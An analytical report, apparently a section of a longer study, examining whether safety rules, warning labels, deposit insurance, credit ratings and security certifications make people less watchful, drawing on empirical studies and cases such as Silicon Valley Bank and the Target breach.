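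If parents had begun leaving lighters about, as feared earlier, injuries among older children should have risen, but they fell by half. The most likely reason is that a lighter most four-year-olds can't operate is also too difficult for some six-year-olds. Older children's parents may still have taken less care, but not by enough to cancel this benefit. Because older children seem to have benefited too, the earlier estimate by Smith and colleagues, which used them as the comparison group, probably understates what the standard achieved.

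Lighters are a weaker test than caps of whether carelessness spreads to uncovered products. The standard applied to about 98% of the lighters people used, and the injury records leave out matches and barbecue lighters, where any new carelessness might have shown up. Caps protected only some of the products in the medicine cabinet. They also annoyed adults every time they opened a bottle, and a parent could defeat one by leaving it off. If caps did backfire while lighters did not, these differences may explain it.

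### What people infer from a missing label

Regulators did not choose at random which medicines or lighters to protect, so researchers had to guess what would have happened without that protection. Experiments on warning labels avoid this problem because researchers randomly choose who sees the labels and which items carry them. These experiments also test spillover directly by measuring what people think of the unlabeled items.

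*The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied warnings on false news headlines. Fact-checkers can't examine everything, so a headline without a warning may be true or just unchecked. Readers who assume somebody has checked it will believe it more.

Some of that extra belief is reasonable. Let *p* be the reader's initial estimate that a headline is true, and *q* the chance that a false headline gets a warning. If true headlines never get one, the probability that a headline without a warning is true is

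*p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))*

If *p* and *q* are both 50%, the answer is 67%. If *q* is 10%, it is only 53%. Readers can overestimate *q*, just as parents can overestimate how much a bottle cap protects their children. Someone who thinks fact-checkers catch 90% of false headlines, when they actually catch 10%, will be 91% confident in a headline they haven't flagged, when 53% would be correct.

In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans judged the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. Some participants saw no warnings, while the others saw six of the 12 false headlines marked as disputed by fact-checkers. The warnings lowered the perceived accuracy of the marked headlines from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. They slightly raised it for unmarked headlines, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false ones and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. When asked what a missing warning meant, 21.5% of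 participants said that fact-checkers had verified the headline.

Two-thirds of the unmarked headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Someone who knew these proportions should have gained much more trust in the unmarked headlines than the participants did. But the participants didn't know the proportions, and many may not have noticed the small warning.

In the second experiment, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Three-quarters of the false headlines carried a red "FALSE" stamp. The stamp cut willingness to share those headlines from 29.8% to 16.1%, but willingness to share unstamped false headlines rose to 36.2%. Across all the false headlines, willingness to share still fell to about 21%. The increase for unstamped false headlines offset about 16% of the reduction for stamped ones, compared with about 27% for false headlines in the first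 experiment.

The net effect of warnings depends on what share of false headlines they cover. If the effects per headline stayed the same as in the first experiment, warnings would increase overall belief in false headlines when they covered fewer than about a fifth of them. On the same assumption, the second experiment's results imply that warnings would increase overall willingness to share false headlines when they covered fewer than about a third. The effects would probably change with coverage, because readers who see few warnings have less reason to think that fact-checkers have looked at the other headlines. But readers may not know how few headlines fact-checkers cover.

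Pennycook and colleagues also tested a remedy. When they stamped "TRUE" on three-quarters of the true headlines, people's extra willingness to share unstamped ones disappeared and reversed slightly. A missing stamp now clearly meant that nobody had checked the headline. A safety regulator could similarly require uncovered products to carry a notice that they have not passed the test.

The European Union and China have adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, but platforms are unlikely to catch all of it. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts. Six of the posts had AI-made or AI-altered images, and some participants saw labels on three of those six. With the labels, belief that the labelled scenes had really happened was about 0.09 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, and belief in the unlabelled images was about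 0.02 higher.

That increase is not necessarily harmful, since most of the unlabelled images were genuine news photographs. Belief rose by 0.024 for the genuine photographs and by 0.011 for the unlabelled AI images. The second rise was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to establish that the two differed. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, a preprint reporting two larger experiments with 11,044 people, also found that labelling only some AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The labels made people less willing to believe and share posts even when the claims in them were true.

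These spillovers are small, but each experiment took only minutes, and the participants risked nothing by being wrong. Over months of seeing labels, people could get more used to trusting whatever lacks one, or they could learn how often problems go unlabeled.

An AI label also covers only one kind of danger. It identifies how an image was made, but a genuine photograph can accompany a false claim. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, tested whether labels would make people think harder about the truth of every post, which would mean that partial labelling raises vigilance generally, or lead them to judge a post's truth by its label. Their 1,354 participants in the United States and the EU rated true and false claims accompanied by AI-made or human-made images.

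The results supported the second possibility. People who saw labels were better at rejecting false claims with AI images, but worse at rejecting false claims with human-made images and at accepting true claims with AI images. Overall, they were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. They kept relying on labels even when Höltervennhoff and colleagues deliberately put some on the wrong images. The remedy that worked for headlines would not solve this problem, because a label correctly certifying that a photograph is genuine might make a false claim beside it more convincing.

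## Does official protection stop depositors, investors and banks from checking risk?

Parents may put too much trust in a child-resistant bottle cap. Bank depositors can have a better reason to stop checking for risk, because the government guarantees that they will get their money back if their bank fails, usually up to a limit. This guarantee is called deposit insurance, and its limit in the United States is $250,000.

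Banks are fragile because customers can withdraw their deposits at any time, while the loans those deposits fund may last for years. If many customers withdraw at once, the bank has to sell its assets at a loss, and the last in the queue may get nothing. So even a sound bank can fail because its depositors expect each other to run. In 1983 the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig showed that a credible guarantee of deposits removes the reason to run. In their model the guarantee costs nothing because nobody ever has to claim on it. But Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt point out in *Deposit Insurance and Market Discipline* (2024) that the model's banks hold only riskless assets. The model therefore can't show whether insured banks gamble.

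Market discipline is the pressure that depositors and investors put on a bank by watching its finances and withdrawing their money or charging more interest if the bank looks risky. They will do this only if they could lose money and have good enough information to tell a risky bank from a safe one.

### How insurance can encourage gambling

Suppose a bank's owners put in $10 and its depositors $90, and ignore ordinary interest. The bank can make safe loans that return $104, or risky loans that are equally likely to return $120 or $80. The risky loans return only $100 on average.

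But the owners prefer the risky loans. Safe loans leave them $14 after they repay the depositors. Risky loans leave them $30 half the time and nothing the other half. That averages $15, because the owners don't have to make up the depositors' $10 loss when the loans go bad.

Uninsured depositors who can see that the bank is gambling will demand a promise of $100, because they will receive only $80 if the loans fail and need to get back $90 on average. The gamble then leaves the owners $10 on average, which is only what they put in, so they choose the safe loans. But insured depositors have no reason to ask for more than $90, so the bank gambles. On average, the owners gain $1 compared with the safe loans, and the insurer loses $5.

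This is moral hazard in the strict sense, and nobody in the example has made a mistake. The insurer could prevent it by charging the bank $5 for taking the gamble, or by forbidding the risky loans. Either way, officials would have to do the checking that depositors have given up.

Uninsured depositors react to risk. Kane and Demirguc-Kunt (2001), in *Deposit Insurance Around the Globe*, review research showing that riskier American banks paid more interest on deposits above the insured limit, which was then $100,000. Insured depositors also react to risk when they doubt the guarantee. In 1987, when the insurer of American savings and loan associations was deeply insolvent, riskier associations had to pay more even on fully insured deposits.

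### The first American insurance schemes

Between 1907 and 1917, eight American states passed laws to insure deposits in state-chartered banks. Federally chartered national banks operated in the same towns but could not join. The protection was therefore partial, and comparing the insured banks with the uninsured ones is an unusually useful way to test whether protection stops people from checking risk.

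Calomiris and Jaremski (2016), in *Stealing Deposits*, used the accounts of 9,027 state banks and 1,925 national banks from 1900 to 1920 to compare insured banks with uninsured ones in the same states, and both with banks in neighbouring states. Insurance raised insured banks' deposits by 30.8% and their loans by 24.9% relative to the comparison groups. It also reduced their cash by 3.5% and their capital by 2.6%, both relative to assets. Capital is the owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything.

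The 30.8% difference-in-differences estimate overstates how much insured banks grew, because insurance also affected the uninsured national banks they were compared with. By the same estimates, national banks in the insured states lost 13.8% of their deposits, partly to their insured neighbours, while insured banks' deposits rose by only 15.6%. The national banks also became more cautious, holding more cash and capital, perhaps because lending was getting riskier and their depositors were still monitoring them.

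Calomiris and Jaremski found that deposits at uninsured state banks grew more slowly if the bank had lent out more of its assets, held more foreclosed property or had less capital. At insured banks, these warning signs had almost no effect on deposits, although depositors still responded somewhat to capital.

Timing helps rule out other explanations. Nebraska and South Dakota passed deposit insurance laws in 1909 that did not take effect until later laws activated them, in 1911 in Nebraska and 1916 in South Dakota. Deposits shifted sharply towards state banks only after the insurance was active. If a local boom had caused both the laws and the deposit growth, the shift should have come earlier.

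The extra risk depended partly on a boom, however. Crop prices almost doubled between 1914 and 1919, and insured banks expanded most in counties that grew the crops whose prices rose. Differences in exposure to the boom explain one-third to two-thirds of insurance's effects on growth and risk-taking. When prices collapsed after 1920, the insurance schemes collapsed too, and depositors lost money in every insured state but Texas. The states had never promised to top up the funds, so many depositors had been less protected than they believed.

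Studies of these schemes disagree about their effect on risk. *Deposit insurance, bank risk-taking, and failures* (Aldunate, 2019) also found that insured banks attracted more deposits, but found no overall effect on risk-taking or failures. Calomiris and Jaremski criticized an earlier version for comparing only one year before insurance with one year after it, in three pairs of states. The published article covers all eight insured states, so the criticism may no longer fully apply. Chung and Richardson, also studying the 1920s, found no link between insurance and the overall number of bank suspensions, but they did find an unusually large rise in suspensions caused by mismanagement.

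These findings are easier to reconcile if insurance prevents some runs but also lets some banks take bigger risks. The number of failures could then stay about the same even as depositors stopped checking their banks. The evidence that depositors checked less is therefore stronger than the evidence that insurance made more banks fail.

### Bolivia and the large depositors

When Bolivia introduced deposit insurance, its credit registry was already recording individual loans, including the grades that banks privately gave them. *Deposit insurance and bank risk-taking* (Ioannidou and Penas, 2010) uses these records to compare lending before and after the change. Afterwards, banks were more likely to make loans that they themselves graded as risky. Those loans carried higher interest rates, and borrowers defaulted on them more often. This is good evidence that the banks knowingly took more risk.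 It is weaker evidence that insurance was the only cause, since other things in the economy may have changed too.

Ioannidou and de Dreu (2006) found in *The Impact of Explicit Deposit Insurance on Market Discipline* that the loss of discipline came mainly from large depositors, who had previously done most of the checking. The effect also depended on how much of the money the insurance covered. Discipline weakened significantly when coverage exceeded 60% and disappeared at 100%. A limit on coverage can therefore protect small savers, who seldom check a bank's accounts anyway, while leaving larger depositors a reason to keep checking.

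### Calm years, crises and supervision

Comparisons between countries show that the effects of deposit insurance depend greatly on the officials who take over the checking. In *Does Deposit Insurance Increase Banking System Stability?* (2000; final version 2002), Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache studied 61 countries from 1980 to 1997. Countries with explicit deposit insurance tended to be more likely to have a banking crisis. The association was strongest where coverage was extensive, where the scheme had built up a large fund, and where the government ran it. It was not statistically significant in countries with strong institutions, as judged by factors such as the quality of the bureaucracy and the enforcement of contracts.

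The link between deposit insurance and banking crises is fragile. A yes-or-no measure of insurance was significant only at the 10% level, and Kane and Demirgüç-Kunt report that the result did not hold when other researchers left out developed countries. The results about scheme design are firmer. It is also hard to know whether insurance caused crises or whether countries with shaky banks were more likely to adopt it, though Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache found no sign that the second explained their results.

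Deposit insurance should do the most good in a panic, so a study that covers mostly calm years may miss its main benefit. *How does deposit insurance affect bank risk?* (Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Zhu, 2014) examines 4,109 banks in 96 countries, looking separately at 2004–06 and the global financial crisis of 2007–09. It classifies countries by the insurance each had in 2003, to avoid counting guarantees that governments introduced because of the crisis.

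The main measure of safety was the z-score, which compares a bank's profits and capital with how much its profits usually vary. The z-scores of banks in insured countries were about 38% lower than those of similar banks elsewhere in the calm years, but about 25% higher in the crisis. Averaged over the six years, insurance was still associated with more risk. Half of those years were crisis years, a far higher share than usual, so a longer period might make insurance look worse. But a bank failure does more damage during a panic than in a calm year, and a simple average doesn't account for that.

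Anginer and colleagues also measured how far each bank's shares fell on the worst 5% of days for its national stock market, a sign of how much it would add to a general crisis. They split countries by the legal powers of their bank supervisors, such as the power to replace a bank's managers:

| Extra fall in bank shares on bad market days, 2004–06 | Strong supervisors | Weak supervisors |
|---|---|---|
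| Countries with deposit insurance | 0.14 points (not significant) | 0.61 points |
| Countries that insured deposits in full | 0.02 points (not significant) | 3.40 points |

For insurance in general, the two estimates are too imprecise to prove that supervision made the difference. The contrast is much clearer for full coverage, though only about 2% of the observations came from countries that had it. The index also counts supervisors' formal powers, whether or not they use them. The best reading is that official checking can replace much of the private checking that insurance removes, but full coverage without strong supervisors is dangerous.

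### Moving outside the perimeter

The regulatory perimeter separates the firms that a financial rule covers from those it doesn't. If a rule makes lending more expensive for banks, borrowers may turn to similar lenders outside the perimeter, so risk can move there even if no one becomes careless.

Firms can also leave a protection scheme. When losses mounted in the early American insurance schemes, members had to pay more to cover other banks' failures, and sound state banks escaped by switching to national charters. After the schemes began to collapse, these switches were almost eight times as common, relative to the number of state banks, as in neighbouring states. The departures left the insurance funds with fewer healthy members to pay for the failures.

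Britain offers a cleaner measurement of lending that moved outside a rule. Its regulators used to set a separate minimum capital requirement for each bank and sometimes changed it. The requirements applied to British banks and to the British subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' branches in Britain, which their home regulators supervised. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, found that banks lent less when their requirements rose, while competing foreign branches lent more. The branches' extra lending offset about a third of the reduction.

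In this report's terms, that is an offset of about 33%, so the rule kept most of its effect on lending. The offset in risk could be larger or smaller, because how safely a branch makes the same loan may depend on how carefully its home regulator supervises it.

### When rules rely on credit ratings

Credit rating agencies sell opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. American bank regulators have used these ratings in their rules since the 1930s. By the 2000s, a bank needed $4 of capital to hold $100 of ordinary home loans, but only $1.60 to hold $100 of securities backed by such loans and rated AAA, the highest grade. A bank therefore benefited from a high rating even if it did not believe the rating.

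The ratings were badly wrong. The rating agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the 2008 crisis.

Investors still did some checking of their own. Adelino (2009), in *Do Investors Rely Only on Ratings?*, looked at mortgage securities issued between 2003 and 2007. Below AAA, investors had demanded higher yields on securities that later did worse than others with the same rating, so they must have known something the ratings left out. Among AAA securities, which made up most of the market, yields did not predict performance.

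We would expect that pattern if people stop checking whatever an official rule treats as safe, but it doesn't prove that the rule was responsible. AAA securities also attracted cautious investors who wanted to avoid research and who might have trusted the ratings without encouragement from regulators.

In 2010 Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. National banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a bond is safe enough to hold. A better-documented reform came in 2009, when state insurance regulators stopped using ratings to set insurers' capital requirements for home-mortgage securities and hired the investment firm PIMCO to estimate losses instead.

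Becker and Opp (2013), in *Regulatory Reform and Risk-Taking*, found no sign that the new estimates were biased. But regulators also changed how they turned estimates into requirements, so that insurers needed enough capital to cover expected losses but not unexpected ones. By 2012, insurers had to hold about $4 billion in capital against mortgage-related securities, compared with about $19 billion under the old system. Taking ratings out of the rules gave insurers a different outside opinion to rely on and lowered the capital they had to hold in case it was wrong, but it did not make them do their own checking.

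### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, the sixteenth-largest lender in the United States, failed within two days in March 2023. It had bought fixed-rate bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Most of its customers were businesses with deposits far above the insured limit of $250,000, so they had good reason to check its finances. Its published accounts had shown large losses on the bonds for months, but the run began only when the bank announced that it had sold some of them at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March.

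The lack of insurance therefore did not guarantee careful checking. Perhaps the customers did not read banks' financial statements, or perhaps they expected a rescue. The government did repay all of them in full, and Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt argue that this will make large depositors elsewhere expect the same.

Silicon Valley Bank is also a test of how lighter rules affect supervisors. A 2018 law raised the threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter standards from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, and the Federal Reserve relaxed its rules for mid-sized banks the following year. The bank then grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review of its failure to act. Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, led the review.

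The review found that supervisors had noticed many of the problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. But supervisors underestimated how serious the problems were and did not force the bank to fix them quickly. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Barr concluded that the lighter rules and this change of attitude had both weakened supervision.

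The rules also mattered directly. The old rules would have required the bank to hold more assets that it could sell quickly, and it would have fallen about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. Supervisors could then have acted on a clear breach instead of a judgement that they had to defend.

In this case, supervisors became less forceful as the rules became weaker, which suggests that rules can support vigilance by giving officials grounds to act. That does not fit the idea that rules make officials complacent. But this is a single case, and Barr favoured stricter rules before he led the review. We also cannot separate the effect of the lighter rules from that of the leaders who wanted lighter supervision as well.

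### Stress tests

A stress test estimates how much money a bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. The Federal Reserve began publishing results for individual large banks in 2009. If official reassurance makes investors check banks less carefully, these tests should be a clear example, because investors can see which banks passed.

Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner (2017), in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests*, found no evidence that the tests had reduced investors' incentives to gather their own information about the banks. On the days when results came out, investors traded more, and the tested banks' share prices moved more than usual, up or down. The riskier and more indebted banks seemed to be the most affected.

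Two of the three researchers worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, so they were judging their own institution's work. They found no loss of private research, but that doesn't prove there was none. Still, the result makes sense because the Federal Reserve's stress tests gave investors estimates of losses and capital to compare with their own, and investors could still lose money if a bank did badly. A AAA rating, by contrast, reduced a security's risk to a grade that lowered its owner's capital requirement.

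Published tests can still draw attention to the wrong danger. The Federal Reserve's 2022 test assumed a severe recession with very low interest rates, so it did not cover the kind of loss from rising rates that destroyed Silicon Valley Bank the next year. An investor who treated a pass as proof of general safety would have learned little about a bank's exposure to that risk.

### Hazards that no one insures

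Most safety rules don't promise to pay anyone who gets hurt. If a law requires AI developers to publish their safety tests, the possible victims still have as much to lose as before. The moral hazard argument depends on people being protected from losses, so the findings on insured depositors should not be used to estimate how careless people would become under such rules. The argument does apply to some extent if compliance protects a firm from lawsuits, or if the firm expects the government to rescue it, because other people then bear part of its losses.

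The evidence on ratings applies better to technological risk, since no one had insured the people who bought AAA securities. They relied on someone else's judgement because it took less effort than checking for themselves and the rules rewarded it. A company that accepts a supplier's security certificate without asking questions may be doing the same. The movement of activity outside regulation doesn't depend on insurance either. It requires only a rule that is burdensome to follow and a similar activity that the rule doesn't cover.

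Official protection also had more private checking to displace in banking than it does with most hazards. Large depositors could read a bank's accounts and take their money elsewhere, but people who live near a chemical plant usually can't inspect it and would find it hard to move. Where the public could never check much, the larger danger of an official rule is that insurers, investors or the firm's own engineers will check less.

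## Does passing a security audit make an organisation more secure or less watchful?

In a security audit, an auditor checks a company against a list of requirements, and the company gets a certificate to show to its customers, its insurer and its board. Like a AAA rating, the certificate may lead any of them to stop asking questions. But the audit may also have forced the company to fix weaknesses it had ignored for years, so certification could make people either more or less watchful.

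### What a payment-card audit covers

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits data from the major credit cards. Visa led work on the first version in 2004, and in 2006 five card companies set up a council to run the standard. It is binding in practice, although no legislature wrote it, because a business that breaks it can face fines or lose the right to take cards.

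A company first works out its scope, which is mainly the part of its network that holds card data. Within that scope it must put the standard's controls in place, such as running antivirus software and fixing any weaknesses that hired testers find when they try to break in. A qualified assessor then inspects the systems, and the company gets its certificate if it passes. The frequency of inspections depends on how many card payments the company handles. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) reports that companies that fail are commonly fined $5,000 to $100,000 a month until they fix the problem.

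### Flaws that survive perfect compliance

Stevens and colleagues examined what dangers would remain if an organisation followed a security standard exactly and did nothing else. Six researchers divided up three standards and read them line by line: the 2016 version of PCI DSS, the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax records, and one of the security standards for the North American electric grid. They recorded every passage that could leave an organisation exposed and dropped the ones they couldn't agree on, which left 148 flaws. Four outside experts then assessed 49 of these, including nearly all of the most serious.

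| Standard | Controls | Flaws found | Flaws assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The experts confirmed a flaw if they had seen it cause security problems in practice. The grid expert confirmed only one of nine flaws, partly because other grid standards fill some of the gaps. This expert had also helped write the grid standards, so may have judged them leniently.

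The findings describe organisations that do only what the standards require, and some do more. The two experts on tax records worked for New York City's cyber security agency, which had extra safeguards that removed several of the flaws. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, which gives organisations little reason to do more. The study shows that a fully compliant organisation can be insecure, but it didn't compare organisations with and without a standard, so a flawed standard may still be much better than none.

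### How compliance can displace security

A fixed checklist goes out of date. The tax agency's standard made people change their passwords at set intervals, although research had shown that this leads them to write new passwords down near their computers. Stevens and colleagues concluded that the agency had forced organisations into a worse decision than they might have made on their own. The tax agency had copied that part of its standard from an old guide by NIST, the US standards agency, which had since updated the guide twice. The researchers tried nine times over three months to report the flaws to the tax agency, but received only automated replies.

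Compliance can also shift effort towards the systems an auditor will inspect. Some organisations have redesigned their networks so that fewer systems fall under an audit. This can help security, since isolated card data is harder to reach. But under the 2016 card standard, a company could pass with no protection on the rest of its network, and an intruder who got in there could try to reach the card data. Stevens and colleagues thought such an attack unlikely but very damaging, and reported that the drafters of the next version had already widened the coverage in response.

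Attention also shifts towards an audit as it approaches. According to one payment card assessor, companies often put off repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. New York's compliance team spent about four months preparing for a single audit of its tax records. Some of that work fixed real weaknesses, but it took time that the same people could have spent looking for dangers outside the standard.

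In the electric grid, looking for more dangers could cost a company money, because the regulator could fine it up to $1 million a day for a violation, even one it had found and reported itself. The grid expert thought this encouraged companies to do the minimum and keep quiet about what they learned. Smaller power producers also had to meet fewer requirements, and the expert worried that attackers could use public information to identify them.

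Finally, managers may treat the certificate as proof that the company is secure, though the people closest to the systems mostly don't seem to. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 security professionals in essential services such as health care and finance. Only ten thought that compliance was enough to provide even basic security, and 37 said that their organisations had gone beyond it. This is good evidence that compliance need not make specialists complacent, but the researchers recruited partly through personal contacts, and people who volunteer for such a survey may work at unusually careful organisations. The survey also provides little evidence about chief executives and directors, who may know only that the company passed. And organisations often added the extra measures after a security incident, so in those cases the incident made them look further.

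The law can give managers a good reason to care mainly about the certificate. A 2018 Ohio law shields businesses from liability for data breaches if they follow a recognised framework such as NIST's (Choi, 2025, *NIST's Software UnStandards*). This creates moral hazard, because customers bear more of the losses. The law may still improve security if it persuades businesses with weak protection to adopt the framework, but a business that already meets it has less reason to do more.

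### What one breach can prove

Target, one of the largest American retailers, passed its payment-card audit in September 2013. That November and December, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers and the personal details of up to 70 million customers. The breach had cost Target $248 million by the time the Congressional Research Service published *The Target and Other Financial Data Breaches*.

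Target hired security experts from Verizon days after the breach became public. In a confidential report obtained by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), they found that nothing inside the network would have stopped an intruder from reaching every cash register in every store. During the attack, Target also appears not to have responded to automated warnings that someone was installing malicious software, according to Senate staff cited by IBTimes UK.

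The Target case shows that a company can pass an audit and be badly insecure two months later. We can't tell from it whether passing made Target careless, since companies that have never had an audit ignore warnings too. To find out, we would need to know how Target's staff would have treated the warnings if the company had failed the audit or never taken it.

A list of such cases also cannot show whether audits work, because it leaves out uncertified companies. Digital Transactions noted at the time that Target was joining a growing list of companies that had suffered a breach within a year of passing an inspection. But suppose 1,000 certified retailers suffer 10 breaches a year and 1,000 similar uncertified ones suffer 30. Certification would be preventing two-thirds of breaches, and newspapers could still report 10 breaches at certified companies every year.

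### Voluntary and mandated security in hospitals

Hospitals provide better evidence because researchers can compare many of them. Kwon and Johnson (2014), in *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, studied how security spending and legal requirements related to the rate of security failures. They called investments proactive if an organisation made them before suffering a failure, and reactive if it made them afterwards. The sample was 2,386 health care organisations between 2005 and 2009, according to Temple University's *Week 13 Reading Summary (HK)*.

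Proactive investment was associated with fewer failures, while reactive investment made no clear difference. The association was weaker under legal pressure. When investment was measured in money, each extra unit of proactive investment was associated with a failure rate about 4% lower without legal pressure, but only about 1% lower with it. One explanation is that organisations under a mandate buy whatever satisfies it instead of working out which threats they face.

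The same results link legal pressure itself to far fewer failures, so they are not clear evidence for displacement. For an organisation with no security investment, the estimated failure rate was 79% lower where the law applied. That advantage shrank as investment grew, so the law seems to have helped most where organisations were doing least. Kwon and Johnson corrected for the possibility that more careful organisations choose to invest early, but no correction of this kind is complete. The 79% is also an extrapolation, because almost no organisation invests nothing in security. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than the numbers.

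*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals by Kwon and Johnson, suggests the same. They grouped the hospitals by how well developed their security operations were. Compliance significantly improved security at the less developed hospitals and had no effect at the more developed ones. If compliance had made the more developed hospitals less watchful, we would expect their security to have got worse.

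How a hospital complies probably also matters. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) distinguish hospitals that adopt security measures in substance from those that adopt them more for show, and argue that the difference affects how much hospitals gain from their spending. An auditor with a checklist may not be able to tell the two apart, because both may have the same equipment.

### Cyber Essentials and the problem of selection

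Britain has a simpler certificate, Cyber Essentials, meant to stop only common attacks from the internet. It covers firewalls, secure settings, user access, malicious software and software updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation fills in a self-assessment that a certification body reviews. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent tests. Both certificates last a year. The scheme is voluntary for most organisations, but the government requires it for some contracts.

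Pye Tait Consulting's government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) surveyed 606 organisations with a current or lapsed certificate and 516 that had never had one. Certificate holders rated their concern about attacks at 5.8 out of 10, against 3.7 for the others, the opposite of what we would expect if the certificate lulled people. About three-quarters of holders had taken security measures beyond those the scheme requires, and 71% said the scheme had made their organisation take security more seriously.

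Organisations that already worry about security may, however, be more likely to seek a certificate. Certified organisations thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. But 35% gave a contractual requirement as their main reason for first joining, and only 16% said they wanted better security. A few interviewees called the scheme a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts. Organisations that joined for contracts may not have been unusually careful, but a firm that handles sensitive government data has more to worry about than a typical firm.

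People's ratings of their own vigilance are also hard to trust. When Pye Tait Consulting asked whether the whole organisation took cyber security seriously, 96% of certificate holders agreed, and so did 94% of organisations that had never held a certificate.

Certificates do reduce one kind of checking. Among certificate holders, 48% said they spent less time vetting a potential supplier if it had the basic certificate, and 59% said so for Cyber Essentials Plus. Certificates are partly meant to save this time, and saving it is a mistake only if the buyer relies on the certificate for dangers it doesn't cover, such as a targeted attack by skilled intruders. The scheme may have increased other checks, since over half of the certificate holders interviewed said it had prompted them to tighten security checks in their supply chains.

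Insurance records avoid the problem of self-ratings. Pye Tait Consulting cites 2022 figures in which organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same insurance policy. The NCSC, the UK government's cyber security agency, gives a later figure of 92%, which it attributes to the insurer whose free cover comes with the certificate. In a 2024 speech, the cyber security minister cited the 92% as proof that the scheme improves security.

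The 92% gap in claims doesn't prove that certification makes organisations more secure, because careful organisations make fewer claims with or without a certificate. Suppose that each year careful organisations make one claim per 1,000 organisations and careless ones make ten. If every certified organisation is careful but only half of the others are, the others will make 5.5 claims per 1,000. Certified organisations will then make 82% fewer claims, even if the certificate does nothing. These assumptions are strong, though, and producing a 92% gap would take stronger ones. The certificate probably does prevent some attacks, but we can't work out how many from the claims data.

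Certified organisations are also a small minority, which makes it more likely that they are unusual. In early 2024, just over 31,000 of more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Take-up has since grown, but CyberSmart, which sells security services, counts 46,245 certificates in the year to June 2026, still under 1% of the eligible total.

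The government could learn more by comparing incidents at firms that had to certify for a contract with incidents at similar firms whose contracts didn't require it. But when asked in December 2025 how many certified organisations had reported incidents, the minister Narayan (2025) replied in *Cybercrime* that the government doesn't hold that data.

### Laws that make companies report breaches

Every American state now requires companies to tell people when a breach may have exposed their personal data. Such a law need not specify how a company should protect the data. It relies on the company's fear of embarrassment and lost customers, and it alerts the people affected so they can watch their own accounts.

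Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from breaches by about 6% on average. They compared identity theft reports made to the Federal Trade Commission, using the fact that states passed the laws at different times. Drafts of the paper had different results. Schneier on Security's *State Data Breach Notification Laws* reports a reduction of only 2% from an early draft, and iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft?* quotes a draft that found no statistically significant effect.

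We should expect a small effect. Company breaches caused at most 35% of known identity thefts, so even a law that ended these breaches would leave most identity theft untouched. Reported thefts, like calls to poison control centres, may also understate the benefit, because people who learn of a breach are more likely to check their accounts and report a theft.

Woutersen (2017) examined breaches between 2010 and 2016 and found that organisations went longer between breaches in states that require companies to also notify credit-reporting agencies. This fits the idea that wider disclosure makes companies more careful after a breach, but those states may differ in other ways.

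*Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of data breach notification laws as an open question. Averages may also mislead because the laws vary so much, as an article described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* points out. For example, some states make companies notify regulators, and states differ on how likely harm must be before a company has to tell anyone.

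### Rules that make a firm find its own risks

A rule can also require an organisation to look for its own weaknesses and deal with what it finds. American hospitals faced such a rule when the government began encouraging them to adopt electronic health records and they had to attest that they were making "meaningful use" of them. For 2011, the only privacy and security requirement was to carry out or review a security risk analysis and make the necessary updates, according to the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP, 2010).

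Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, and compared how their breaches changed. Matching deals with selection much better than the Cyber Essentials surveys do, although it can only account for differences the researchers could measure. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

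The pattern for outside attacks looks more like hospitals fixing problems once than forming a lasting habit of searching for risks. It doesn't look like they became less watchful either, since their results should then have got worse. The early rise in accidents could have come from staff learning new record systems, or from hospitals getting better at noticing mistakes.

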